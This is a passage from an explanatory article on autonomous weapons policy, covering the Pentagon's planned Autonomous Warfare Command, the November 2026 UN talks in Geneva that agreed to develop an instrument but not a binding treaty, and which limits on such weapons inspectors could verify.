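The command doesn't exist yet. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it and then notify Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth described may need a law. The Senate committee's bill contains a rival plan for a similar command with more limited purchasing powers.

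The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not help much.

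The command could strain the directive's review process. If it fielded 50 autonomous weapons and engineers substantially changed each one twice a year, three officials would have to approve each of the 100 modified versions twice, or nearly four approvals a week. They might give each weapon as little attention as a tired officer gives a target, or the deputy secretary might start granting waivers routinely.

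Funding is growing faster than oversight. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones for all the services, started with $225 million in late 2025, and that the Pentagon requested about 240 times as much, roughly $54 billion, for fiscal year 2027. In a June letter about the directive, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether the group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

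### The limits under discussion in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the review conference in November, but had not settled whether it would be binding.

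Several of the limits under discussion resemble the directive's, but a treaty could fix them in advance instead of leaving them to each commander.

One proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature, like tanks, radars and missiles. This works best when an object's shape is almost enough to show whether it is a lawful target. A tank is usually a lawful target, unless its crew is surrendering, but a pickup truck could belong to a militia or a farmer.

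Limits on duration and area would reduce false matches, as the loitering munition example shows. Negotiators would struggle to agree on specific limits, because 15 minutes could be far too long over a town and too short to be useful over the open sea.

A limit on the number of attacks matters most when many weapons share the same software. If a truck launches 50 munitions and each has a 5 percent chance of a wrong attack, the expected number of wrong attacks is 2.5. The result could be much worse, because a fault that makes one munition mistake a fuel truck for a launcher could affect all 50. If a person had to examine the results after every five attacks, such a fault could cause at most five wrong attacks before someone could notice it.

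To intervene, an operator needs a radio link and enough time. An operator watching a munition dive from 500 metres away at 50 metres a second has 10 seconds to call it off. A treaty could require a weapon to abandon its attack if it loses the link, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons to build autonomous weapons.

### The Red Cross's proposed bans

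The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people. The treaty would restrict the development and use of all others, according to Anews. The committee worries that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This makes it difficult to limit the weapon's effects on civilians, as the law requires.

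The ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold, because nobody can fully predict a machine-learning model, and even a rule-based missile can surprise its designers. Negotiators would have to decide how often, and under what conditions, a weapon may do something unexpected before the ban applies.

The ban on targeting people is clearer. It would rule out a drone that hunts soldiers by their body heat, but it would still allow a weapon to destroy a tank with people inside. It also avoids one of the hardest problems for a machine, telling whether a person has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

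The Pentagon's directive contains neither ban. Senior officials could approve an autonomous weapon that targets people. Their approval would be required because the directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment.

### What the conference decided

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Its members gave the government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether to make it a binding protocol.

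Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to a Swiss broadcaster's report relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

The conference's president and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the result a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu admitted that the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

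Both descriptions are reasonable. The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, which is more than the earlier discussions produced. But the governments that blocked a binding treaty this time can block one again in two years.

The number of supporters depends on how one counts. The Red Cross cited a resolution, approved by a UN General Assembly committee the previous month, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure, from midway through the conference. A committee vote commits a government to very little, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how many would push for a treaty.

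### The arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty accept that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but they complain that it gives little guidance on how long a machine may search or what it may look for. They also say it leaves doubt about who is responsible when the machine selects the wrong target. The UN human rights office adds that weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminals. A treaty wouldn't bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories making weapons they could steal or buy.

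National policies are also easy to change. Trump ordered a rewrite of the American directive with a single sentence in a memorandum, and no other government had a say. Supporters of international rules want them in place before armies come to depend on these weapons, because giving up a weapon already in service is much harder than agreeing not to build it.

The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is enough. This is partly right, since that law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. But states already had that prohibition when they agreed on the protocol against blinding lasers, and they still found a specific rule worthwhile.

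A stronger argument against a treaty is that autonomy might protect civilians. The June memorandum states that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and a machine doesn't fire out of fear or revenge. If a future weapon were better than soldiers at avoiding harm to civilians, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. There is little public evidence that any weapon is that good yet, so the argument is a better reason for a treaty that members can revise than for having no treaty.

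Rivalry is probably the bigger obstacle. The same memorandum says America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". CSIS warns that Russia is learning from fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. But the same analysis concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. Russia's lead may therefore be smaller than the warning implies.

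A government that fears its rivals will gain an advantage would welcome a treaty that restrained them, but its willingness to accept one would depend largely on whether it could detect cheating.

### Which limits an outsider could check

As with the nuclear pledges, inspectors would do better with limits that the hardware enforces than with software settings.

| Limit | What an inspector could examine | What could escape notice |
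|---|---|---|
| Target types | Sensors, and how a sample behaves in trials | A new target profile loaded later |
| Duration | Battery or fuel tank | A longer search time set in software |
| Area | Maximum range | A search box moved or enlarged within that range |
| Number of attacks | Warheads on each launcher | Whether a person checks the results between attacks |
| Ability to intervene | Radio receiver | Whether the software obeys it and anyone is watching |

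A battery that lasts 20 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour can't carry a munition more than about 33 kilometres, whatever its software does. States could agree on a maximum battery size for munitions that attack by themselves, and inspectors could check a sample. The rule would be crude, because several towns may lie within 33 kilometres of the launch point, and a factory could get around it by fitting larger batteries later. It would also be hard to apply only to autonomous weapons, since an identical drone may need an operator's approval to attack.

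Human approval is the hardest requirement to check, because a strike that an operator approved looks the same from the ground as one that nobody approved. Jamming can provide a clue, since drones that keep hitting moving vehicles after losing every radio link must be guiding themselves, unless they are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. But an operator may have selected each vehicle before the link failed, which would make self-guiding drones semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

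Records would be better evidence. If a treaty required weapons to keep hard-to-alter records of what they detected, why they attacked and whether anyone approved, investigators could reconstruct a suspicious strike. The Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon keep some of this information for its own use. Sharing it with other governments would be much harder, because an enemy could learn from it how to fool the weapon. As of late November the Pentagon hadn't even published its inquiry into the Minab school strike.
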